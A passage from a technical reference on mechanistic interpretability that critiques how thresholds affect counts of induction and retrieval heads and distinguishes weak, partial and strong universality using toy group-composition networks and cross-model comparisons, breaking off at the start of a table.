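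Two heads can write the same feature after finding it in different ways, for example one by a literal match and the other by a loose one, and matching their output features misses this difference. Splitting the activation by earlier token shows which tokens the heads read, but not why they attended to them. If several heads write a feature together, a match supports a claim about the group, not about any one head.

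The dictionary may also lack features for the heads in question. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of GPT-2 small with reconstructions, one layer at a time, on the indirect object identification task. The model performed about as well as before with layers 1 to 6 reconstructed, but the reconstructions of layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had noticeable errors. Layers 7 to 11 contain the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and the copy-suppression heads. If a copy-suppression head had no matching features in another model, the first explanation to check would be an incomplete dictionary.

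A good match shows only that two features activate together, so one should also remove the feature from each model and compare how much the loss increases and where. When Kissane and colleagues removed the "board" feature, 82% of the increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. Removing a matching feature from another model should have a similarly specific effect.

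## How the choice of threshold changes the count

Matching features requires a cut-off for the correlation. The other criteria need cut-offs too, because attention patterns, weights and ablations all give continuous scores. Before reporting that a model has seven induction heads, a researcher must decide how high a head has to score to count as one.

### Four kinds of cut-off

An absolute cut-off selects heads that score above a fixed value, such as a prefix-matching score (average attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token) of 0.3. A rank-based cut-off selects a fixed number or share of the highest-scoring heads, such as the top 1%. A ratio cut-off selects heads whose score exceeds some multiple of a baseline. To set an ablation cut-off, a researcher lowers the threshold until removing all the heads above it destroys performance on some task.

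A rank-based rule, such as taking the top 1% of heads, can't show that a model lacks a type, because the rule itself sets how many heads are counted. It selects 10 heads in any 1,024-head model, even an untrained one. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads by prefix matching in the models they trained on data where each token was independent of the last, but a top-1% rule would have selected some anyway. Such rules are still reasonable for choosing heads to ablate, because the ablation can show that the chosen heads do nothing.

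An absolute cut-off can give a count of zero, so finding heads above it in every model is informative. Comparing the counts is fair only if a given score means the same thing in each model, which may not be true if the test texts differ in length. Dividing each score by a baseline is supposed to correct for such differences, but whether it does depends on the baseline.

### False members in large models

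Many claims of universality require only that each model has at least one head of the type. This becomes easier to satisfy by accident as models grow, for the same reason that the best match among many candidates looks good by chance. If each of $H$ non-members has a probability $p$ of passing the test, and they pass independently, the probability of at least one false member is

$$1 - (1-p)^H$$

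The table shows the result for $p = 0.5\%$. The last column gives the value of $p$ that would keep the probability of at least one false member at 5%.

| Heads | Expected false members | Probability of at least one | $p$ needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (GPT-2 small) | 0.7 | 51% | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1,024 (Llama-3-8B) | 5.1 | 99% | 1 in 20,000 |

Suppose a researcher tests six models for a type that doesn't exist, and counts a model as having it if at least one head passes the threshold. If each head independently has a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that all six models appear to have the type is about 2% with 144 heads per model and over 96% with 1,024.

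One remedy is to compare the count with the number expected by chance. In a 1,024-head model, about 10 heads would have to pass before the probability of getting that many by chance fell below 5%. Another remedy is to retest the heads that passed on new text. If errors on the two tests are independent, a non-member has a 0.0025% chance of passing both, and the chance of any false member among 1,024 heads falls from 99% to about 2.5%.

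Retesting removes only random errors. For example, a head that always attends a fixed distance back will pass every prefix-matching test with the same sequence length. Systematic errors like this are probably the bigger problem for scores averaged over hundreds of tokens.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, based a claim of universality on an absolute cut-off. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

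$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. They tested models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, while 45% to 73% scored zero. They concluded that all models that can use long contexts have retrieval heads, and that these make up roughly 5% of the heads in each.

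Chance can't explain this result, because a head whose strongest attention fell on a random position in a 1,000-token text would hit the right token about once in 1,000 tries. As expected, removing the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, also left every model the researchers tested with a score below 50 on the needle test, while removing random heads did much less damage.

Other types of head could also pass the test. Once the model has written the first token of the needle, an induction head will attend to the token that followed it in the needle, which is the next token of the answer. If the model repeats a ten-token needle word for word, an ideal induction head could score 0.9, even though the question doesn't affect where it attends. The 5% therefore probably includes some ordinary induction heads.

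The similar shares may also depend on the cut-off. Wu and colleagues separately counted heads that copied at least one token in every test. They found 12 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in a long-context version of Yi-6B, although both models have 1,024 heads. The paper is not entirely clear about which cut-off the 5% refers to. The main text gives 3% to 6% for scores above 0.1, while a figure caption gives less than 5% for scores above 0.5, a different claim but a compatible one.

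Several of the eleven models are fine-tuned or extended versions of others on the list, and their scores correlate above 0.8 with those of the original. The sample therefore includes only six separate pretraining runs if Mixtral was built from Mistral-7B, as Wu and colleagues presume. They attribute the correlation of below 0.1 between families to different pretraining, but a low correlation would be expected anyway because head numbers are arbitrary.

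### A second definition of retrieval heads

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that a strict copying criterion misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it. They score each head by its total attention from the words of a question to the passages that answer it, averaged over the question's words. They computed this score on realistic tasks, using as few as 70 examples, and took the highest-scoring heads.

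In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the agreement between the two definitions depends on how many top-ranked heads are compared. The two top-32 lists share 8 heads (25%), and the two top-64 lists share 32 (50%). Random lists would share about 1 and 4 heads, so the overlap is eight times the chance level at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the 25% overlap as a sign that the two sets have distinct roles. The 50% overlap suggests that the definitions agree fairly well about which heads are involved in retrieval but rank them differently.

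Removing the top 32 heads by the new score made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 by the original score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test. The new score therefore seems better at finding the heads this model depends on. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of heads in advance (16 for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 for one with 70 billion), so the new score doesn't provide a new count of retrieval heads. Choosing the number in advance suits their purpose of building a search tool from the heads.

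### Counting induction heads in Llama 3

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, report that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and some score as high as 0.98. They note that the score is only a proxy for the induction mechanism. For their ablations, they chose heads by rank rather than by a score cutoff, replacing the outputs of the top 1% and top 3% of heads (about 10 and 31 heads) with averages.

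The table shows two of their tasks, each with ten labeled examples in the prompt. In the first, the model decides whether four letters alternate, as in X H X H. In the second, it labels pairs of words by category, such as a fruit and an animal. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy before | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | −31.6 | −5.4 | −39.8 | −11.6 |
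| Word categories | 99.4 | −3.2 | −0.1 | −30.0 | −1.1 |

A researcher who removed only the top 1% of heads would conclude that induction heads hardly matter for word categories, but removing the top 3% makes them seem essential. Perhaps the heads ranked between 1% and 3% take over when the strongest are missing. They may also match more loosely, which this task needs because the examples never include a word pair from the same categories that shares a word with the query. Either way, a claim that the task depends on induction heads has to include the number of heads removed.

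Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found heads that carry a user's stated opinion towards the model's answer. To check that these were not simply induction heads, they classified a head as an induction head if it scored above the model's 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying. Their copying score measures how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct next token, compared with random tokens.

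| Model | Heads | Pass both | Expected if the scores were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,024 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 5 | 1.7 |

Each percentile cutoff passes 5% of heads in any model, or about 51 of 1,024. The number that pass both can range from 0 to 51, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Mistral's 15 heads therefore indicate a closer link between the two scores than Llama's 7, but they don't show that Mistral has twice as many induction heads. If the scores were independent, the chance of 7 or more heads passing both would be between 1% and 2%, so Llama's count is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the scores are linked.

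Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are closely related and have the same number of heads, but one rule gives about 31 induction heads in the first and the other gives 7 in the second. The copying requirement probably accounts for most of the difference. Only 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, so the 95th percentile must be below 0.3. If the scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are similar, Chen and colleagues used the lower prefix-matching cutoff.

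None of the tested opinion heads passed both cut-offs, but 5 of 20 in Mistral and 3 of 20 in Gemma passed the one for prefix matching. Without the second score, those eight heads would have counted as induction heads.

### Ratios and their baselines

Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, uses a ratio called selectivity. Each test sequence has 256 tokens, and its last token repeats an earlier one. Xu measures how much attention each head gives, from the last token, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The printed formula compares this with even attention over the other positions:

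$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. A head belongs to the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50. The threshold is 100 for previous-token heads and 30 for assigning a head to any of six classes of attention pattern.

A fixed selectivity threshold becomes more lenient as the test text gets longer. With one target and 256 tokens, a selectivity of 50 requires the head to put 50/255, or 0.20, of its attention on the target. With 1,024 tokens it requires only 0.05, while with 51 tokens it requires all of the head's attention.

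By this formula, selectivity on 256 tokens can't exceed 255, even for a head that attends only to the target. But Xu reports selectivities of 681 for an induction head and 27,776 and 98 million for previous-token heads, so the baseline must have been something else, most likely the head's own measured attention to other positions. A table for a small model supports this, because the baseline varies from head to head and is mostly lower for heads that attend strongly to the target. Xu's companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), only calls the denominator a "uniform-other baseline".

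The count also depends on whether the measured baseline includes the first token, where many heads put most of their attention. The table shows the selectivity of three invented heads on 256 tokens. Each head spreads its attention evenly, apart from the attention listed.

| Attention | Printed formula | Measured, all other positions | Measured, without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 on the target | 46 | 56 | 56 |
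| 0.02 on the target, 0.90 on the first token | 5 | 5 | 64 |
| 0.99 on the target | 252 | 25,245 | 25,245 |

With a cut-off of 50, the first head fails under the printed formula but passes under the other two. The second head puts just 2% of its attention on the target and passes only if the baseline leaves out the first token. Xu's description doesn't specify which version applies, so it is unclear how much attention the 50-fold cut-off requires.

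Measured baselines also exaggerate differences between nearly perfect heads. If the baseline includes all other positions, a selectivity of 27,776 corresponds to about 99.1% of attention on the previous token, and a selectivity of 98 million to about 99.9997%. The two heads would do almost the same thing, even though their selectivities differ by a factor of 3,500.

The choice of threshold makes one of Xu's observations hard to interpret. Three smaller models each have exactly one previous-token head with a selectivity in the tens of thousands, and Xu suggests that this is a real regularity. Among the larger models, a threshold of 10,000 gives two such heads in Pythia 1B, one in OLMo 1B and none in OLMoE 1B-7B. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 gives three in OLMoE and leaves the other counts unchanged.

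### Setting the cut-off by ablation

Xu chose the 50-fold cut-off using Pythia 410M. Removing the model's 11 heads above that cut-off reduced accuracy on the test sequences from 3.7% to zero. Xu then applied the same cut-off to three larger models and checked the choice by trying cut-offs of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100. Here are some of the results, with accuracy converted to correct answers out of 2,000.

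| Model | Correct before | 50-fold cut-off | Other cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 3 heads, 5 still correct | 30-fold: 6 heads, 1 correct; 10-fold: 11 heads, 0 correct |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 3 heads, 1 still correct | 100-fold: 2 heads, 1 correct |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 4 heads, 0 correct | 30-fold: the same 4 heads |

Xu concludes that the models implement induction at different "granularities", with two sharp specialists in OLMo, four heads in OLMoE and six or more in Pythia. The count for OLMoE is the most convincing because it is the same at cut-offs of 30 and 50. Pythia's count doubles when the cut-off is lowered from 50 to 30, so it goes from having fewer induction heads than OLMoE to having more.

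The numbers of correct answers are too small to determine where each circuit ends. In Pythia, whether the circuit has 3 heads or 11 depends on five test sequences. OLMo answered only 20 sequences correctly to begin with. The log-probability of the correct token, which Huang used, would be a better measure.

A larger problem is that an ablation cut-off measures how many heads must be removed to break a task, not how many perform it. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B also reduced induction accuracy to zero, though none of them was among its three induction heads. Once enough heads have been removed to break the task, removing more induction heads can't lower accuracy. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers reproduced 3.5 percentage points of the 4.8-point drop in accuracy.

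### The "conserved" share of specialized heads

The preprint's broadest claim is that about 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialized work, regardless of model size. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were during training, took the top of the list, and counted those with a selectivity of at least 30 for one of the six classes.

| | GPT-2-style, 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
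| All heads | 144 | 144 | 384 |
| Top of the list | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Classified | 28 | 27 | 65 |
| Share of all heads | 19.4% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

Xu examined the top 20.8% of heads in each model, so the share classified could not exceed 20.8%. Xu could classify most of these heads, so the results had to fall a little below that limit. If Xu had examined only the top 15 heads in the two smaller models, the same method would have given about 10% for both. Xu describes the range of model sizes as eightfold, but the largest of these three models is only 3.3 times the size of the smallest.

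Xu also notes that the ranking curve bends at between 16% and 21% of heads in all three models. This is some reason to stop there, but it doesn't show that the remaining heads have no identifiable function. The preprint reports that at least 70% of heads in Pythia 410M count as first-token heads at the same cut-off of 30. First-token heads are one of the six classes and make up 20 of the 65 heads in the table. Applying the rule to all 384 heads would therefore classify at least 70% of them, rather than 17%.

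As independent support, Xu offers a count based on a noise floor. For each model, Xu measured selectivity for a randomly chosen position instead of the true induction target, repeated this 500 times, and used the 99th percentile as the threshold. The share of heads whose selectivity for the true target exceeded the threshold was 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu accepts that the share is not universal and restricts the claim to models of similar size within a family.

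Even the agreement within Pythia is weak support, because the first method counts heads of six classes in a preselected group, while the second counts all heads with more induction attention than noise would produce. The figures also conflict with another part of the preprint, where Xu recommends a selectivity of 2 as a first filter and reports that this is above the noise floor in every model and keeps 21% to 38% of heads. If only 4.7% of OLMo's heads exceed the noise floor, a filter set above that floor can't keep 21% of them.

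Xu's figures for Pythia 410M show how far the number of induction heads in one model depends on the rule.

| Rule | Induction heads among 384 |
|---|---|
| Induction is the head's strongest class, top 80 heads only | 1 |
| Selectivity of at least 100 | 8 |
| Selectivity of at least 50 | 11 |
| Above the noise floor | 71 |

The first rule is too strict. Head 11.14's strongest class is first-token, with a selectivity of 287 compared with 124 for induction, yet removing this head alone halves the model's induction accuracy. The last rule is probably too lenient for most purposes, because a head can exceed the noise floor and still give the target very little attention.

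### What to report

A study helps readers most by publishing the score of every head, because they can then apply any cut-off. They can also see whether there is a natural gap in the scores, like the one below the successor head in Pythia-1.4B. Where there is no gap, as with Elhelo and Geva's relation scores, comparing whole distributions makes more sense than counting heads.

A paper that reports a count should give it at several cut-offs. A claim that one model has more heads of a type than another should hold over a wide range of cut-offs. It is best to choose the main cut-off using models outside the comparison, as Xu did with Pythia 410M. Otherwise, a researcher can lower it until every model has at least one head of that type.

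Researchers also need separate null scores for each model, computed from the same texts with the same formula but with the target moved to an irrelevant position. An untrained copy of the model is another useful control. The null sample has to be large, because 500 draws are too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000, which is roughly what a claim about a single head in a 1,024-head model requires. If the head's score isn't far above every null score, retesting it on new text takes less compute than drawing a large enough null sample.

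Counts and shares can support different conclusions. Xu reports that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. At the 50-fold cut-off, Pythia 410M has 11 induction heads and Pythia 1B has 3, but Pythia 1B has only 128 heads in total. The shares are therefore 2.9% and 2.3%, and within this family the number of induction heads is close to proportional to the total. For retrieval heads, a constant share of 5% would mean about 50 in a model with 1,024 heads and 250 in one with 5,000. Whether two such models have "the same" retrieval heads depends partly on whether the claim is about the count or the share.

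## Weak, partial and strong universality

Similar counts or shares of heads show only that heads in different models pass a test at similar rates, not that they work the same way or that a particular head in one model has a counterpart in another. The terms "weak universality" and "strong universality" distinguish some of these claims. They come from experiments on networks far smaller than a language model, where researchers can check nearly every step of the computation.

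### One family of circuits, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

They tested both claims on group composition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One example is the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. Another, called $S_5$, is the 120 ways of rearranging five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ and has to output $c = ab$.

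The proposed algorithm uses representations in the sense of group theory. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is largest when $c = ab$.

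For addition modulo $n$ the matrices are rotations, and the logit becomes

$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, picks out one representation. Suppose that $n = 7$ and the correct answer is 0. With $k=1$ alone, the correct answer gets a logit of 2 and its closest rivals, 1 and 6, get 1.25. Adding $k=2$ raises the correct answer to 4 and lowers the rivals to 0.80. A network can use any set of frequencies, but several together make the answer clearer.

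Chughtai and colleagues trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. For every group, the representations a network learned explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights, on average over the seeds. Removing the part of the computation that the algorithm predicts also made the networks perform badly.

The choice of representations was less predictable. $S_5$ has six nontrivial ones, of dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Fifty feed-forward networks that differed only in random seed most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Some learned others, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The number of representations also varied, and transformers learned fewer than feed-forward networks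 despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

### A dispute over the algorithm

Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup for rearrangements of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. It found neurons that test where an item ends up.

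One neuron, for example, tests whether the combined rearrangement puts item 5 in place 1. Suppose the rearrangement applied first moves item 5 to place $i$, and the next one moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. Item 5 then ends up in place 1 exactly when $i = j$. The neuron adds a number that depends on $j$ to one that depends on $i$:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
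| Number added for $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added for $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when $i = j$. Since the neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each item and place, identify every rearrangement. The rearrangements that put a given item in a given place form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call these coset circuits. This algorithm does not multiply any matrices.

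The two algorithms are hard to distinguish by their logits. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. The number of these cosets that contain both $ab$ and $c$ is one more than the trace. If a wrong answer $c$ puts three of the five items in the same place as $ab$, the trace is 2 and the number of cosets is 3. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a good fit between logits and traces can't show which algorithm produced the logits.

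Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial one-dimensional case. They also tested the coset account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, while reversing the sign of only one input's contribution reduced it to zero. Replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value, so that negative sums count too, lowered the loss.

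*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the neurons fit both descriptions, but argues that neither explains how the neurons work together. In this account, a network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute, and it has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors. The standard representation needs five vectors and therefore at least 25 neurons.

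This account also explains some of the apparent arbitrariness in what the 50 networks learned. The other four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons, and networks learn it less often. In general, networks more often learn the representations that need fewer vectors. Strong universality still fails, because nobody can say in advance what a given network will learn, but the odds are partly predictable.

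To test how complete their account is, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. A similar program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge their translation of that account may have been too pessimistic.

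All the networks passed the tests the two earlier studies applied to individual neurons, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, they found specific departures from their account, such as missing pairs of vectors. Similarly, every model might have heads that pass the test for a type, while only some models use the mechanism researchers have in mind.

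### One description for clocks and pizzas

Researchers had also found two different mechanisms for modular addition, the clock and the pizza. Both place $a$ and $b$ on a circle, but the clock adds the two angles, whereas the pizza averages the two points. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

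With the ordinary theorem, you can identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder is consistent with a set of numbers below 91, and only 10 is in both sets.

A prime modulus such as 7 can't be split this way, but waves of different frequencies can still narrow down the candidates. When the correct answer is 0, the wave with $k=1$ is positive for 6, 0 and 1, and the wave with $k=2$ is positive for 3, 0 and 4, so only 0 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets.

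They tested the account on feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers. Replacing first-layer neurons with pure waves usually left accuracy at 100%. Later layers of the transformers also needed a more complicated kind of wave. They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and the number they found in the networks grew at about that rate.

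*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports the link between these mechanisms with equations in which the discs formed by pizza networks are a linear projection of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. It covers only modular addition, and concludes that universality probably holds there. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups. They have tested only modular addition themselves, and rely on Stander and colleagues' work for networks trained on rearrangements.

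### Whether weak universality can be false

One could object that weak universality is impossible to refute, because whenever two networks differ, someone can propose a more abstract description that covers both. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. That level of abstraction seems reasonable, but descriptions can be far more abstract. Almost any network that can add "combines several partial clues about the answer", and almost any attention head "reads something useful from earlier text". If descriptions this broad count, weak universality is true but uninformative.

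The objection is much weaker if the shared description has to predict the effects of interventions in a new model that wasn't used to write it. Weak universality allows some details to vary, so the researcher may first measure them, such as which frequencies the new network uses. The description must then predict what happens when the researcher changes a particular component.

The approximate remainder theorem predicts how removing a frequency changes which wrong answers are closest. In the example with $n=7$ and frequencies 1 and 2, the closest wrong answers are 1 and 6, and removing frequency 1 should make them 3 and 4. This change can't be predicted from the description "combines several partial clues".

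The theory does not hold for networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies rather than a number that grows with $\log n$. McCracken and colleagues exclude these networks from their claim and don't know why they differ.

Successful predictions are weak evidence for a description if a rival description makes the same ones. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, and got results in the same direction. So the successful predictions supported the coset account much less than a failed one would have counted against it. Accuracy guarantees like Wu's are better positive evidence, but nobody can list every possible input to a language model. For attention heads, the practical option is therefore to choose interventions for which rival descriptions predict different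 results.

Induction heads would allow a test of this kind. The two-head mechanism depends on what a previous-token head writes at the target token, while pointer arithmetic depends on what an earlier head writes at the current token. Replacing the earlier heads' output at the target token should disrupt the two-head mechanism but not pointer arithmetic, and replacing it at the current token should do the opposite. If two models share the two-head mechanism, these replacements should produce the same pattern of results in both. The looser claim that both models have heads that detect repetition could hold whether or not the results match.

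### Different things that models can share

Some disagreements about universality arise because people use the word to mean different things. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four notions and say that each is usually a matter of degree. The last column applies each notion to networks that do modular addition.

| Notion | What the models share | Networks that add |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the same outputs for the same inputs | shared by all accurate networks |
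| Algorithmic | the same computational steps | depends on whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm |
| Representational | the same information in their activations | partly shared, since the frequencies vary |
| Implementation | individual components with the same specialized job | shared where both networks have neurons for the same frequency |

Gurnee and colleagues give induction heads and successor heads as examples of implementation universality, and most claims about head types are of this kind. Two models can share components without sharing an algorithm, for example if both have induction heads but use them at different stages of a task. Pythia and Mamba may use the same algorithm for induction, but with different components, since Mamba has no attention heads.

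Trott names five axes of correspondence: functional, positional (absolute or relative depth), developmental (timing in training), relational (links to other components) and configurational (region of weight space).

"Functional" has different meanings in the two lists. Gurnee and colleagues use it for the input-output behavior of a network or part of one, while Trott asks whether individual components meet a definition, wherever they are. Trott's functional axis is therefore closer to what Gurnee and colleagues call implementation universality.

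Trott makes function the minimal standard partly because a claim that some head performs a function can carry over to another model, while a list of head coordinates can't. He compares this with neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, gene expression, timing and connections even though individual nervous systems differ in their details.

He thinks induction heads do well on four of the five axes. They meet the same definition in models of different sizes, develop similarly, occupy similar relative positions and work with previous-token heads. He says the last of these is true by definition, although a high prefix-matching score doesn't establish that a head works with a previous-token head.

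Trott also tested previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. In nearly every case, the highest previous-token score in the model began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models it rose earlier and faster and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were less consistent. Trott notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient to establish a function, so these results are better evidence about timing than about the axis he considers essential. He also tracked only the top score in each model, which could look the same whether one head or five had learned the pattern.

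"Universal" can also describe heads within a single model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal heads" for heads whose removal damages many capabilities at once. The paper, which studies Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, contrasts these with task-specific heads, which a model needs for a task such as mathematics but not for unrelated tasks. The number of tasks a head matters for does not establish whether other models have a counterpart to it.

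### Number comparison in six models

Many findings fall between weak and strong universality because they hold for some models but not others. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ACL's student research workshop, reports one such finding. Each of the six models studied correctly answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?"

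To find the heads involved, they ran each model on a question with the two numbers swapped, which changes the right answer. They then inserted one head's output from the original question and measured how far this moved the logits back toward their original values, where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. They also plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation to see at which layer the "yes" and "no" questions form separate groups. In the Qwen models, they used path patching to measure how strongly one head influences the answer through another.

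| Model | Scores of the top three heads | Relative depth of the top head | Groups already separate in that layer's input? | Strongest path between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.67 | no | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.61 | no | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.61 | no | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 0.64 | no | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | 0.47 | yes | not measured |
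| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.60 | yes, partly | not measured |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads create a "greater than" signal. In Llama and Gemma, the signal appears earlier, and the strongest heads seem to pass it on. The researchers describe the computation in these two models as spread over many heads.

The results support the main contrast, but not every part of it. Gemma's top heads have nearly equal scores, so no single head stands out. But Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a larger gap than in any Qwen model. The case that Llama works differently therefore depends mostly on where the signal first appears. A plot of the two main directions can miss a signal that lies along another direction, so the "no" entries don't prove that the information is absent. Training a linear classifier on the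 same activations would be a better test.

The evidence for a shared circuit within the Qwen family is also uneven. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B both have an earlier head that influences the two leading heads. The strongest paths in the other two Qwen models are much weaker, and the strongest in Qwen2.5-7B doesn't involve the top head. There is no evidence about paths in Llama and Gemma, because the researchers had no clear set of heads to test. These two models are also the largest of the six and the only ones labeled as instruction-tuned, so they differ from the Qwen models in more than family.

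A careful claim of partial universality would therefore specify what is shared and by which models. All six models are sensitive to the first digit of each number. In the four Qwen models, the strongest head is 61% to 67% of the way through the layers, and the two groups of questions separate at that point. Two of these models also show a similar connection from an earlier head. Work by Tigges and colleagues and by Xu suggests a similar boundary for the indirect object task, where the components are consistent across Pythia sizes but removing them has different effects in different model families.

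### A graded scale

The terms "weak", "partial" and "strong" don't specify which test two models have passed. The five-grade scale below is original to this reference and does specify the test.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Passes the score | each model has at least one head of the type | a fixed cut-off, with a chance level measured separately for each model |
| B. Similar share | about the same fraction of heads pass | comparable tests and agreement over a range of cut-offs |
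| C. Same weights-level mechanism | the heads compute where to attend and what to write in the same way | the QK and OV weights, including the earlier components that the heads rely on |
| D. Same causal role | each model uses the heads for the same purposes | the same interventions on the same tasks, with random controls and checks for backup heads |
| E. One-to-one match | each head has its own counterpart in the other model | matches in both directions, closer than those between heads of the same model |

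The grades don't follow a single order from weak to strong. Two models can use the same mechanism in very different shares of their heads, which satisfies C but not B. Heads in two models can also match closely in what they attend to and write, while only one of the models has backup heads that hide the effect of removing its head.

Weak universality requires evidence at grade C or D, because it claims shared mechanisms, and a score can't show that mechanisms are the same. Ideally, the evidence would include predictions about models the researchers had not yet examined. Strong universality requires evidence at grade E in every comparable model, along with C and D, since two heads can match without doing the same thing for the same reason. Researchers can claim partial universality at any grade, provided they specify the models, head types or aspects the claim covers.

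The next table places four head types on the scale. "No result" means that none of the studies named so far reports one, though other researchers may have tested it.

| Grade | Induction | Retrieval | Successor | Name-mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
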